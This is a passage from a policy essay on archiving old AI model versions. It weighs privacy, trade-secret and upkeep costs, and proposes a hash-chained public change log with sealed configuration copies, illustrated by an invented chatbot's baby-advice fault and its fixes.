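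**Privacy.** Models can memorise personal details from their training data, and it is unsettled how far a person's right to have data deleted applies to a model's weights. *Computational modelling for decision-making*, a 2018 paper about computer models in general, warned that opening up a preserved model can raise privacy problems when the model depends on data from individuals. If a model were released, no one could delete anything afterwards. The other designs can limit access, and a deposit law could build on EU privacy law's allowance for archives in the public interest. None of the designs requires the company to keep users' conversations, which are much more sensitive.

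Weights, prompts and filters contain trade secrets that competitors would like to see. That is a serious objection to releasing old versions, but a much weaker one to keeping them in a company archive, which reveals nothing until somebody opens it. If the versions are held in escrow or made available on demand, confidentiality agreements can protect the company much as they do when outside experts test its models before launch. Secrets also lose value with age, so waiting a few years before depositing a model would remove most of the harm.

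**Upkeep.** A file of weights is useless without software that can run it, and new processors can break old software. The company can package the model with its original software, but it still has to test that the two work. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion of Anthropic's promise, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time, and another thought that reinstalling the necessary software might cost more than the computing. An annual test would be a sensible compromise. The company would save a model's answers to a few hundred prompts before retiring it, then check once a year that the restored model still gave a similar mix of answers. A library would struggle to do this, and volunteers would probably do it only for popular released models.

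On balance, the company should keep the weights of old versions and let approved researchers and courts' experts use them in supervised sessions. An independent organisation should hold whatever is needed to prove that the company has not altered the weights. Releasing weights publicly is better suited to older, low-risk models. Legal deposit is more useful to historians than to people investigating a recent failure.

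### The smallest useful record

Companies could start with a public, dated log of changes and a sealed copy of the *configuration* behind each entry, which would cost much less than any of these archives. The configuration is everything that determined what users got, apart from the web itself. It would include the name and hash of the weights, every version of the system prompt, the descriptions of the model's tools, the filters, the search and routing rules, the settings, the software version and the share of users affected. Companies could automate both the logging and the copying.

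1. Whenever the company changes the product for any part of the public, its software saves the full configuration.
2. The software adds some random characters to the file and calculates its hash. Without them, someone who knew the old prompt could guess the new line and check the guess against the hash.
3. The company publishes the time, a one-line description and the hash. It can hold back the description of a security fix for an agreed time, but not the entry itself.
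4. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If the company later altered or removed an entry, the rest of the log would no longer match the copies that outsiders had saved.
5. An independent organisation stores an encrypted copy of each file. A regulator, a court or an approved researcher can have it opened, and the hash proves that it is the original.

For the invented Tarn Chat, part of the log might look like this.

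| Time (UTC) | Public description | Sealed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026, 09:00 | Website moves to snapshot tarn-3-2026-08-11 | Configuration 38 |
| 2 October 2026, 10:30 | Snapshot tarn-3-2026-10-02 released in the API; website unchanged | Configuration 39 |
| 25 November 2026, 16:40 | System prompt: avoid questions about babies. Reason: reported failure | Configuration 40 |
| 26 November 2026, 15:10 | System prompt: removed yesterday's line, added a rule on honey before 12 months. Reason: same report | Configuration 41 |

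The newsroom found on 18 November that the website recommended honey for a seven-month-old while the API gave the right advice. The log would show that the two were using different snapshots, which likely explains the different answers. It would also show that the first repair blocked harmless questions for a day. Because Tarn AI fixed the fault in its own system prompt, other companies' products that use the August snapshot through the API may still have the fault. The newsroom could warn those companies' customers, which it could not do if it knew only that the website had improved.

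The sealed files would be small. Twenty changes a day at 200 kilobytes each come to about 1.5 gigabytes a year, which costs about three cents a month to store at the price assumed above. Filters that are trained models are bigger, but the company needs to store each version only once.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a small team that already keeps private records of the model file, time, prompt, settings, software and a hash for each speech recognition model it releases in three Kenyan languages. But according to *The AI Feature Sunset Playbook Nobody Writes* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, most teams with less than two years' experience of running AI features have no single history of their prompts, which end up scattered across "three repos, two config systems, and one Slack thread". A team without that history may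 be unable to reconstruct its own failures.

The largest companies publish parts of such a log. Google and OpenAI date the changes to their API models, and Anthropic dates its prompts. But according to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes only one version of the main prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions. Sealed copies would preserve those versions without making them public.

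A log of this kind can't prove that the company recorded every change, or that users got the sealed configuration. Outside monitors could compare their alarms with the log and ask the company about any alarm without a matching entry. An auditor could arrive unannounced, copy the configuration from the live servers and check it against the latest sealed file. If the company had also kept the weights, the auditor could restore the old version, ask it the questions the public had asked, and compare its answers with the ones people had saved.
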